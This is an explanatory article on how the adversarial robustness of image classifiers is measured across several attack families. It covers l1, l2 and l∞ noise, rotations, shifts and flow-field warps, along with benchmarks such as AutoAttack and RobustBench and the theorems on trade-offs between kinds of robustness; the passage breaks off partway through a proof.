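# Measuring a classifier's robustness to several kinds of adversarial attack at once: l1, l2 and l∞ noise, rotations and spatial warps

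## How robustness to one kind of attack is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, and it is now almost always a neural network. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered to make the classifier mislabel it, although a person would still label it correctly. Adversarial robustness is the ability to label pictures correctly despite such alterations. Kinds of alteration include faint noise over the whole picture, large changes to a few pixels, and slight rotations or warps. A network that withstands one kind often fails against another, so its overall robustness is hard to judge. Measuring robustness to a single kind is the older and more settled problem, and the work on several kinds builds on it.

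Most of the evidence comes from three collections of pictures: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, for a total of 3,072 values. Researchers usually rescale these from 0–255 to 0–1. The network receives the picture x as a list of 3,072 numbers, and a noise attack adds a second list of the same length, δ, to it.

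The network computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The attack succeeds if the changed input x + δ gets its highest score for any class other than the true one. Without a limit on δ, the attacker could always succeed by substituting a different picture. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines the threat model as the set of changes the attacker may make. In the simplest case, this set is defined by one attack family, such as noise measured in a particular way, and one attack size ε, the largest change allowed. The paper also assumes that the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights (the "white-box" setting).

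### Four ways to measure noise

A norm condenses δ into a single length. Four are in common use, and *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) glosses three of them in plain words: l0 is the number of changed pixels, l1 the sum of the absolute changes, and l∞ the largest change anywhere. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. (On colour pictures l0 can count either whole pixels or single colour values.)

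Take a change that raises one value by 0.1, lowers a second by 0.2, raises a third by 0.2 and leaves the other 3,069 alone:

- l0 = 3, counting values
- l1 = 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5
- l2 = √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3
- l∞ = 0.2

Whether this counts as a small change depends on the norm. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use the usual limits for CIFAR-10: 12 for l1, 0.5 for l2, and 8/255 (about 0.031, or eight steps on the 0–255 scale) for l∞. For ImageNet, the limits are 40, 3.0 and 4/255. The three-value change is within the CIFAR-10 limits for l1 and l2 but is more than six times the l∞ limit. According to Croce and colleagues, researchers chose the l2 and l∞ limits so that the true label should stay the same for every picture within them.

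It would be convenient if one of these sets of allowed changes contained the others, because then a network robust to the largest set would be robust to all of them. On CIFAR-10 at the usual sizes, none does. Four kinds of noise are enough to show it:

| Noise on a CIFAR-10 picture | l1 (limit 12) | l2 (limit 0.5) | l∞ (limit 0.031) | Allowed under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every value moves by 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 | l∞ only |
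| every value moves by 0.009 | 27.6 | 0.50 | 0.009 | l2 and l∞ |
| one value moves by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | l1 and l2 |
| twelve values move from 0 to 1 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 | l1 only |

Small changes to every value add up to a large l1 or l2 length because each image has so many values. Changing all 3,072 values by c gives an l1 length of 3,072 × c and an l2 length of √3,072 × c, or about 55 × c. At c = 8/255, these lengths are 96 and 1.74, far beyond both budgets. Even changing every value by one step on the 0–255 scale gives an l1 length of 12.05, slightly over the l1 limit. But the same l1 budget allows an attacker to turn twelve values from fully dark to fully bright, a change to each about 32 times what the l∞ limit permits. So l∞ noise can be faint and cover the whole picture, while l1 noise can be a few conspicuous dots. The l2 noise is between the two in character, but the l2 budget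 contains neither of the others. For example, it allows the full 8/255 change on at most 254 values.

Small turns and shifts fall outside all of these sets. If an image has a black area that meets a white one along a vertical line, nobody would notice the whole image moving sideways by one pixel. But one pixel in each of the 32 rows flips between black and white, and with three colour values per pixel, 96 values change by 1. The change has an l1 length of 96, an l2 length of 9.8 and an l∞ length of 1, which are 8, 20 and 32 times the usual budgets. A turn of five degrees moves the pixels near the middle of each side by more than a pixel, so it has a similar effect wherever the picture has edges. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) studied rotations and translations as attacks in their own right because of this mismatch. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial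 Perturbations* (2022) checked it by scaling, turning and shifting every picture in the CIFAR-10 test set and plotting the l1, l2 and l∞ distances to the originals, none of which fell within the usual limits.

Raising ε until the balls include rotations would also let in pictures that look nothing like the original. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) concedes that a large enough ball would cover every picture that looks similar. But Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly. The one-pixel shift needs an l∞ budget of 1, which is above that threshold.

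### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Once the threat model is fixed, the measure itself is simple. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of pictures x whose label stays right for all δ in the threat model

Computing robust accuracy exactly would mean checking every allowed change to each picture, and there are far too many to try. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact value for norm-bounded noise is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently in general), even for single-layer networks. In practice, researchers run an attack, which searches for one harmful δ per picture. A successful search proves that the picture is vulnerable, but a failed search may have missed a harmful change. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value,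 and a stronger attack can only lower it.

Certification methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no allowed change to a picture can alter its label. This bound is often far below the true robust accuracy for networks that weren't trained with certification in mind. For networks that were, it can be close to the measured upper bound. For example, RobustBench's public leaderboard includes a small CIFAR-10 network with a proven l∞ robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%. However, that network's accuracy on unaltered pictures is low, at 44.73%.

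### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on the loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and on the gradient of L with respect to the picture, which gives the direction in which each value should move to make the loss grow. In the l∞ version that Mądry and colleagues used, one step is

x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇L) )

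Every value moves by a small amount α in its harmful direction. The projection Π then pulls any value that has moved more than ε from its original back to that limit. These two steps repeat, and the attack usually starts from a random point inside the ball. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

A classifier's measured robustness depends on the choice of attack. Mądry and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. All three attacked figures are valid upper bounds on its robust accuracy, but only the last is a reasonable estimate of it.

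That network owed its robustness to adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as a problem with two nested parts. The inner part is an attack that finds the allowed δ causing the largest loss on each picture. The outer part is ordinary training, which finds the weights that minimise the average of those losses over the training data. In practice, for each batch of pictures the program runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights on the attacked pictures instead of the originals. It has to attack afresh every time because each update changes which perturbations fool the network. The attack also has to be strong enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at larger ε, the networks overfitted to that attack's narrow range of examples and had no robustness to PGD. Networks that were too small ended up giving the same answer for every picture when trained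 with PGD.

Training for robustness greatly raises accuracy under attack. An ordinarily trained network on RobustBench has 94.78% accuracy on clean pictures and 0.0% under l∞ attack. But robust training also lowers accuracy on clean pictures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, estimated this loss by comparing RobustBench's networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for l∞ robustness lost 7.6 percentage points of clean accuracy on average and had a mean robust accuracy of 53.4%. Those trained for l2 robustness lost 3.5 points and had a mean robust accuracy of 76.4%. The gap between the two groups depends on the sizes of the attacks. Bunzel notes that an l2 budget of 0.5 is a weaker threat than an l∞ budget of 8/255, so these results don't show that l2 noise is an easier problem in general.

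### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture held up well for their own network but not for many later defences.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the failures to two features of ordinary PGD. One is the fixed step size, which leaves the search stuck at mediocre solutions. The other is the usual loss, cross-entropy. Multiply all of a network's scores by a thousand and its answers stay exactly the same, but its stated confidence in the right class gets so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Their remedy was a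 version of PGD that halves its step when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far, together with a loss in which the scale of the scores cancels out:

−(score of the true class − best wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

AutoAttack, the test they built from this, runs four attacks in turn, with no settings for the user to tune:

1. the improved PGD with cross-entropy;
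2. the improved PGD with a form of the new loss that aims at particular wrong classes;
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label;
4. Square Attack, which ignores gradients and tries random changes, keeping those that help.

The test runs each attack only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break, and a picture counts as robust if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran the test on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one network, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight. One CIFAR-10 network fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. The public version of Mądry's network lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, and so ranked above several defences that had been reported as more robust.

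Many of the large drops come from gradient masking, which occurs when a network's gradients vanish or point in directions that don't help an attack. Gradient-based attacks then fail even though the network still misclassifies some nearby inputs. This makes the network seem more robust than it is, and a different attack can lower its measured robustness.

In the clearest case in Croce and Hein's results, a network kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack in the list and 0.00% under the second. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found the problem in seven of the nine uncertified white-box defences it examined from a single conference, and the problem persists. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used attacks adapted to one recent defence to reduce its accuracy under attack from 62%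 to 11% on CIFAR-10, at the usual l∞ size.

RobustBench tries to keep such cases off its leaderboards by admitting only networks that a standard test can measure. It excludes those whose gradients are generally zero, those that behave randomly, and those that run an optimisation procedure while classifying. It then applies AutoAttack at fixed sizes, 8/255 for l∞ and 0.5 for l2 on CIFAR-10, and records any lower score obtained with another attack. On the l∞ leaderboard in April 2026, a network called MeanSparse had the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but a more specialised attack had lowered its score to 73.10%, which put it second to a network at 73.71%. Further down, a defence whose authors had reported 52.4% scored 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a stronger attack.

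AutoAttack misses some adversarial examples even on networks without obvious masking. Scionis and colleagues assembled their own collection of attacks, which did at least as well as AutoAttack on 29 of 30 networks at the usual l2 perturbation sizes. On one ImageNet network, it lowered robust accuracy under l2 attack from 20.3% to 15.5%. For l∞, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only 13 of the 30, so the leaderboard's l∞ numbers look fairly close to the true values.

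### From one family to several

This procedure measures robustness to one family of attack at one size, and the ranking of two networks can change with the family. Scionis and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on the same networks in three norms. One CIFAR-10 network, which Gowal and colleagues trained against l∞ noise, scored 66.5% under l∞ attack, 64.2% under l2 and 9.1% under l1. Another, which Jiang and colleagues trained against l1 noise, scored 35.5%, 62.2% and 52.0% respectively, which is 31 points lower than the first network under l∞ but 43 points higher under l1.

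An average over the families would put the second network slightly ahead, at 49.9% against 46.6%. But an average gives a point of l1 accuracy at size 12 the same weight as a point of l∞ accuracy at size 8/255, and the geometry gives no reason to do so. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) considers both the average and a stricter measure, in which the attacker picks the most damaging family for each picture. Both measures require a list of families and sizes, and rotations are measured in degrees and pixels, so they have no ε in common with noise.

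## Rotations, shifts and warps that defeat networks trained against pixel noise

Degrees and pixels of movement can define a threat model of their own if a few numbers describe the whole attack family. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used three: a horizontal shift δu, a vertical shift δv and an angle θ. With the centre of the picture at (0, 0), their rotation-translation attack moves the pixel at (u, v) to

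u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

The attacker may rotate the picture by up to 30 degrees either way and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet. Black fills the vacated area. The largest changes are easy to see (a 30-degree rotation moves a pixel at the middle of a CIFAR-10 picture's side by about eight pixels), but a person would still name the object correctly.

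The new positions rarely line up with the pixel grid, so the program uses bilinear interpolation, which computes each value as a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. This makes it possible to calculate how small a shift must be to fit within the usual noise limits. In the earlier example of a black area meeting a white one, the noise lengths shrink in proportion to the shift, so the usual l1, l2 and l∞ limits allow shifts of about 1/8, 1/20 and 1/32 of a pixel. A full three-pixel shift fits the l∞ limit only if every value in the picture is within 8/255 of the value three pixels away, which is true of almost no pictures except nearly uniform ones.

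This fits the CIFAR-10 measurements by Rowe, Thérien and colleagues in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, in which no transformed picture fell within the usual limits. In *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, Barbany Mayor (2020) plotted l2 and l∞ distances for one MNIST digit at every combination of horizontal and vertical shift. Equal shifts in opposite directions could produce different l∞ distances.

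### Why grid search beats gradients

Engstrom and colleagues searched for harmful turns and shifts in three ways. The gradient attack is projected gradient descent applied to the three parameters instead of the pixel values, with 200 steps from a random start. The grid search tries five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles in every combination, which makes 775 candidates per picture. The "worst-of-10" attack draws ten random combinations and keeps the most harmful. Ordinarily trained networks had these accuracies (%):

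| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| gradient, 200 steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| worst of 10 random draws | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| grid, 775 candidates | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

Trying ten random combinations of rotation and shift lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the gradient attack was no better than a single random rotation and shift, which left accuracy at 60.9%.

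A gradient only gives the direction in which the loss rises from the current point, so a search that follows it can get stuck on a low peak. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for individual pictures and found many such peaks, as well as large flat regions on MNIST where the gradient gives no direction to follow. For noise attacks, Mądry and colleagues found that many restarts all ended at about the same loss. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the number of parameters explains the difference, since a search over rotations and shifts has only three to adjust to escape a low peak, while a noise attack has 3,072.

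The small number of parameters also makes exhaustive search feasible. The grid here has 775 combinations, whereas trying just two settings for each of 3,072 pixel values would take 2^3072. The grid still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because its points are 2 degrees and (on the small pictures) 1.5 pixels apart, and a harmful angle may lie between two harmless ones. The angles that fool a network often form several separate ranges.

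The number of candidates in a grid search grows quickly as the attack family gains parameters. Barbany Mayor also allowed a shear and separate horizontal and vertical scaling; five settings for each of these three parameters would raise 775 candidates to almost 97,000. He replaced the grid with evolution strategies, which draw transformations at random and concentrate later draws around the most harmful one so far. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) tested a vision system that estimates an aircraft's position while the camera rolls. The improved gradient attack from AutoAttack got stuck and did no better than random search, even though the roll angle was the only parameter. A global search that repeatedly subdivides the range of angles found worse cases at every limit from 2 to 30 degrees.

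### How training changes the result

The next table gives percentage accuracy under the grid search for four kinds of training, with accuracy on unaltered pictures in brackets. Engstrom and colleagues did not test an l∞-trained network on ImageNet.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 26.0 (99.3) | 2.8 (92.6) | 31.4 (76.0) |
| adversarial, l∞ noise | 1.2 (98.7) | 6.0 (80.2) | – |
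| random turns and shifts | 95.8 (99.5) | 58.9 (90.0) | 32.9 (66.0) |
| worst of 10 turns and shifts | 97.3 (99.5) | 69.2 (91.3) | 52.8 (76.1) |

The l∞-trained networks fail almost completely. On MNIST, the weakness is mainly to shifts. A grid of shifts alone reduced the l∞-trained network's accuracy to 34.1% and the ordinary network's to 89.8%, while a grid of rotations alone reduced both to just over 70%.

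Training against l∞ noise seems to give no useful protection against rotations and shifts, and whether it makes a network slightly more or less vulnerable to them seems to depend on the network. In Engstrom and colleagues' results, it hurt on MNIST and helped slightly on CIFAR-10. Rowe and colleagues, who used other networks and a coarser grid of 300 points, found the opposite. On CIFAR-10, their l∞-trained network scored 18.5% and their ordinary one 25.9%, while on MNIST the scores were 0.6% and 0.2%.

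Augmenting the training pictures with random turns and shifts nearly solves the problem on MNIST. On ImageNet it raised accuracy under attack by 1.5 points but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 10 points. Training on the worst of ten random turns and shifts of each picture did much better. This is adversarial training with a crude inner attack, and it took about six times as long as ordinary training. Engstrom and colleagues also tried voting at test time, in which the network classifies several randomly turned and shifted copies of each input and outputs the most common label. The best combinations of training and voting reached 98.5% on MNIST, 81.5% on CIFAR-10 and 56.5% on ImageNet. The voting networks would not be eligible for RobustBench, because they behave randomly.

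Networks fail on rotated pictures even when no information is lost from the corners. Engstrom and colleagues surrounded each picture with enough black that nothing left the frame. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy still fell to 6.6%, and the ImageNet network's fell to 15.4%, lower than without the added black. Accuracy does depend on how the program fills the vacated area, though. A CIFAR-10 network trained with black filling scored 59.9% against attacks that also used black but 40.6% against attacks that used a mirror image of the border, so some of what it had learned was evidently specific to black corners.

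Larger and newer networks still have trouble with shifts. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) found that shifting an image by one pixel significantly changed the internal representation of about 40% of test images in leading models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2. Some architectures are designed to resist cyclic shifts, in which pixels pushed off one side reappear on the other. A realistic one-pixel shift, which brings new content into view at the edge, still fooled such networks 11% of the time.

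The architectural approach works well against cyclic shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports the worst case over a grid of shifts of up to six pixels. A very small standard vision transformer lost 25% of its accuracy and a larger one lost 14%, while the redesigned versions lost 2% or less. But robustness to one kind of spatial attack need not carry over to another. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), a design that greatly improved robustness to shifts did not significantly improve robustness to rotation or scaling.

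### ManiFool and the smallest harmful transformation

An alternative to testing fixed ranges, such as 30 degrees and 3 pixels, is to measure how large a transformation must be to change the label. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) presents ManiFool, an early method that does this with gradients. At each step, ManiFool finds the change to the picture that would most reduce the current label's score relative to other labels, keeps only the part that a small rotation, shift or other permitted movement could produce, and applies that movement. It repeats this until the label changes, does the same for each of the most likely rival classes, and keeps the smallest transformation.

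The size of a transformation is the length of the path that the picture traces as the transformation is gradually applied, divided by the picture's l2 norm. A network's score is the average size of transformation needed to fool it, taken over many pictures, so a higher score means the network is harder to fool.

Engstrom and colleagues doubted that a gradient method could get close to the true minimum, because gradients had done so badly in their own tests. Some evidence comes from MNIST, where Kanbak and colleagues compared ManiFool with Manitest, a slower method that searches a grid. For rotations and shifts together, ManiFool gave an average score of 1.40 in 3.6 seconds per picture, and Manitest gave 1.33 in 23.9 seconds. Over four sets of transformations, ManiFool overestimated robustness by 1% to 9%. The error is small, but it was measured on one small network for handwritten digits,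 and the ImageNet scores have no comparable check. On ImageNet, deeper versions of the same architecture had higher scores.

ManiFool can also supply training pictures. One extra round of training on its transformed pictures raised a CIFAR-10 network's score from 1.13 to 1.78, compared with 1.55 for random transformations of a similar size. These scores are hard to interpret because they don't correspond to any particular number of degrees or pixels.

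### The flow-field attack

A turn or shift moves the whole picture rigidly. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, let every pixel move separately. Their flow-field attack, StAdv, gives each pixel of the new picture a displacement (Δu, Δv), which points to the place in the original where that pixel gets its value. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so the attack has 2,048 numbers to choose. If the displacement leads to the point (u, v), the new value is

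Σ x(q) · (1 − |u − u_q|) · (1 − |v − v_q|)

where the sum covers the four pixels q around that point. For a point 0.3 of a pixel to the right of one pixel and 0.2 below it, the four weights are 0.56, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06. A small change in the displacement changes the weights smoothly, so the attacker can compute gradients.

Without some restraint the attack could scramble the picture. Xiao and colleagues choose the displacements that minimise

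L_adv + τ · L_flow

The first term is the gap between the highest score of any other class and the score of the wrong class that the attacker wants. It falls to zero once the wrong class wins. The second term penalises neighbouring pixels for moving differently:

L_flow = Σ √( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² ), over all neighbouring pixels p and q

The weight τ was 0.05 in the main experiments. This penalty takes the place of a norm bound, but it discourages tearing and wrinkling and doesn't limit how far pixels can move. If every pixel moves by the same amount, all the differences are zero and so is the penalty, however far the picture has moved.

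StAdv in this form therefore has no attack size ε, so it lacks a fixed threat model in which to measure robust accuracy. Its results are success rates at a given τ. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) describes a version with a budget, which confines the displacements to an allowed set and maximises the loss within it.

StAdv succeeded more than 98% of the time against ordinary networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It succeeded less often against networks adversarially trained with PGD and l∞ noise, but still more often than FGSM noise did. On CIFAR-10, StAdv fooled one such network 49.2% of the time and a larger one 31.6% of the time, compared with 22.8% and 14.9% for FGSM. On three MNIST networks, StAdv's rate was between 28% and 50%, and FGSM's was below 10%. Xiao and colleagues seem to have generated these images on undefended networks and then tested them on the defended ones. If so,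 attacking the defended networks directly would probably succeed more often.

StAdv relies on gradients, which had failed for rigid rotations and shifts. Its success fits Engstrom and colleagues' suspicion that the number of parameters matters, since a search over 2,048 displacements has far more ways to get past a low local maximum of the loss than a search over three parameters. The displacements are largest near the edges of objects, where a small movement changes pixel values most.

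To test whether people notice the warping, Xiao and colleagues showed pairs of ImageNet-style pictures for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The 93 participants made 2,740 judgements and chose the attacked picture 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if nobody could tell the difference. The pictures were 299 pixels wide, so the study doesn't show how visible the warps are on the much smaller CIFAR-10 and MNIST pictures used in the tests against defended networks.

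### Does resisting movement cost resistance to noise?

The evidence so far is that robustness to noise does not bring robustness to rotations and shifts. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) make the stronger claim that increasing either kind of robustness reduces the other. They trained one series of networks on random rotations from increasingly wide ranges, up to 180 degrees either way, and another on increasingly large l∞ noise. They then measured how often random rotations changed each network's labels, and how often PGD noise did. Widening the range of rotations in training reduced robustness to noise, and increasing the noise reduced robustness to rotations. The pattern held on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, including for networks with rotation symmetry built into their design.

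Their accuracies for one CIFAR-10 architecture (in %) show the size of the effect:

| Training | Unaltered | l∞ noise, 8/255 | Random turn, up to 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 92.9 | 0.1 | 34.0 |
| random turns | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
| l∞ noise | 80.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
| l∞ noise on randomly turned pictures | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.7 |
| random turns, then both in rising difficulty | 66.6 | 37.2 | 63.0 |

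The first three rows are weak evidence for a trade-off. Noise training lowered accuracy on rotated pictures by less than one point, from 34.0% to 33.1%. Training on rotations could hardly reduce robustness at 8/255, because the ordinary network had none at that noise level. The drop that Kamath and colleagues plot appears at much smaller noise, such as 2/255. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) give some independent support for such a drop in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, where they found that invariance to cyclic shifts can make networks more sensitive to adversarial attacks.

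The conflict is much clearer when one network is trained on both. Compared with the two specialists, a network trained on noise and turns together lost 12 points of noise robustness and 30 points of accuracy on turned pictures. Training on one after the other failed because the second stage erased the gains from the first. Noise training followed by random turns left 0.0% accuracy under noise. The last row uses a schedule that Kamath and colleagues call CuSP, which raises both the angle and the noise in stages. It recovered about 4 of the 12 points and 9 of the 30, so part of the apparent trade-off came from the training method.

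These experiments also use random turns, which are a poor guide to the worst case. Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 60.9% accuracy under a random turn and shift, but only 2.8% under the grid search. A range of 180 degrees includes upside-down photographs, and on MNIST it can turn a 6 into a 9. For the smaller range of 30 degrees and 3 pixels, Rowe and colleagues trained a larger CIFAR-10 network on either noise or movement, whichever was more harmful to each picture. It scored 77.4% under their grid search and 54.8% under l∞ noise from PGD, compared with 18.5% and 56.6% for a network trained on noise alone. Accuracy rose by 59 points under movement and fell by two under noise, which is a very mild trade-off, although the difference in architecture rules out a direct comparison with Kamath and colleagues' figures.

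Kamath and colleagues also prove a theorem, for artificial data with two classes. Each input has one reliable feature, which matches the class with probability p, and many faint features that are informative only in combination. A rotation rearranges the faint features and leaves the reliable one in place. Noise can reverse all the faint features but is too small to flip the reliable one. If a classifier's accuracy under noise is at least 1 − η, the theorem limits its accuracy under random rotation to

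η · p / (1 − p)

*Can we have it all?* concludes that robustness to noise and robustness to rotation cannot both be high, but this depends on p, the probability that the reliable feature indicates the correct class. Suppose p is 0.95 and a classifier uses only that feature. Neither noise nor rotation affects its answer, so it scores 95% under both. The formula permits this score, since 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 0.95. The limit is severe only when the reliable feature is not very reliable. Even then, the same limit applies to unrotated inputs, since the proof in the paper's supplement starts from a known conflict between noise robustness and ordinary accuracy. In Tramèr and Boneh's 2019 theorem on l∞ noise and rotations, the rotation can move the reliable feature itself, so using only that feature no longer works.

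## The 2019 proof that resisting one attack can rule out resisting another

Researchers had run into a similar conflict between different norms of noise before anyone proved a theorem about noise and rotations. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked several classifiers of handwritten digits in three norms. The table gives the accuracy (%) that remained when they combined all their attacks in each norm:

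| Classifier | l∞ noise, 0.3 | l2 noise, 1.5 | Any 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary network | 0 | 8 | 19 |
| ordinary network with rounding | 64 | 3 | 38 |
| Mądry and colleagues' l∞-trained network | 88 | 35 | 0 |
| ABS | 8 | 80 | 78 |
| ABS with rounding | 77 | 39 | 82 |

ABS, the classifier that Schott and colleagues proposed, learns a separate model of what each digit looks like and picks the digit whose model fits the picture best. The versions with rounding turn every pixel fully black or fully white before classifying. No classifier did well in all three columns. The l∞-trained network had the highest accuracy under l∞ noise, but an attacker who could change 12 pixels fooled it every time, a worse result than the ordinary network's.

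Schott and colleagues concluded that the l∞-trained network "overfits" to its norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) disagreed. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, they argued that the network had learned exactly what it was trained to learn, and that the decision boundary that best resists l∞ noise differs from the one that best resists l2 noise. They proved that the two boundaries differ for data on two concentric spheres, one for each class, a test case that *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) had introduced with radii of 1 and 1.3.

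Under the l2 norm, the safest boundary is the sphere halfway between the inner and outer spheres, 0.15 from each class. Under l∞, the set of points within a given distance is a cube. Imagine a cube that rests on the pole of the inner sphere and is just large enough for its upper corners to touch the outer sphere. Its centre is equally far from both classes in the l∞ norm, so the safest l∞ boundary passes through it. In high dimensions, a cube's corners are much farther from its centre than its faces are, so even a small cube reaches the outer sphere. In 500 dimensions, the centre is only 0.033 from the pole. An l2 attack of that size can therefore cross the l∞ boundary, whereas no l2 attack smaller than 0.15 can cross the l2 boundary. The gap widens with the number of dimensions d, because the smaller distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

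It is unclear how far this applies to photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a related result about spheres as a warning about geometry rather than proof that robustness on real images is impossible, since real images are not spread evenly over a sphere. Tramèr and Boneh looked for simpler data that would also cover rotations and leave both classes equally exposed.

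### Average risk and union risk

They state their results in terms of risk, which is the error rate under attack, or 1 minus the robust accuracy. For a classifier f and a set S of allowed changes, the risk is

R(f; S) = E[ max over r in S of 1{f(x + r) ≠ y} ]

The part in brackets is 1 if any allowed change r makes the classifier mislabel the input x, whose true label is y, and 0 if none does. E is the average over the data. (For rotations, x + r stands for the rotated picture.) With n attack families S₁ to Sₙ, there are two natural ways to combine the risks:

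R_avg = (1/n) · [ R(f; S₁) + … + R(f; Sₙ) ]

R_max = R(f; S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ)

R_avg is the mean of the error rates against each attack family, so 1 − R_avg is the average robust accuracy. R_max is the error rate against an attacker who picks the most damaging family for each input, so 1 − R_max is the union accuracy.

Suppose that noise fools a network on 30 of 100 pictures and rotations fool it on 40. The average risk is 35%. The union risk depends on how much the two groups overlap. If 20 pictures are in both, then 50 are vulnerable to at least one attack and the union risk is 50%. It would be 40% if all 30 were among the 40, and 70% if none were. The union risk is never lower than the highest single-family risk, and therefore never lower than the average. Tramèr and Boneh find the average clearer for studying trade-offs, but they consider the union risk more appropriate for security because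 a real attacker can use more than one family.

They call two families mutually exclusive perturbations if every possible classifier has an average risk of at least 1/|C|, where |C| is the number of classes. With two equally common classes this is 1/2, the error rate of a classifier that ignores its input. The definition doesn't work well for more classes. With ten equally common classes, the threshold is only 10%, but a classifier that ignores its input is wrong 90% of the time. This doesn't affect the theorems, which both concern two classes.

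### One strong feature and many weak ones

The data come from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), which used them to study the conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of d + 1 numbers:

- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
- The weak features x₁ to x_d are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d and α is a positive constant.

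With 10,000 weak features and α = 2, η is 0.02. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label 50.8% of the time, so it is almost useless on its own. The sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200 for one class and −200 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

One possible classifier uses only the sign of x₀. Its accuracy is p₀, and l∞ noise smaller than 1 cannot reduce this because it cannot push x₀ past zero. An l1 attack of size slightly over 1 defeats the classifier by applying the whole perturbation to x₀.

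Another classifier adds up the weak features and ignores x₀. An l1 attack has to move the sum by about 200 to change a typical answer, so a budget of 2 has little effect. But l∞ noise of 0.04 can move every weak feature in the same direction, which shifts the sum by 400 and turns a typical +200 into −200. Each classifier resists one attack and fails against the other, and Tramèr and Boneh prove that no combination of the features resists both.

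### Theorem 1: l∞ noise against l1 noise

Theorem 1 covers an l∞ attack of size 2η and an l1 attack of size 2. For every classifier, the average risk over these two attacks is at least 1/2.

The proof needs only one specific attack from each family:

1. The l∞ attacker subtracts 2yη from every weak feature. For class +1, the mean of each one falls from η to −η, and for class −1 it rises from −η to η. The weak features now have exactly the distribution that belongs to the other class, while the strong feature is unchanged.
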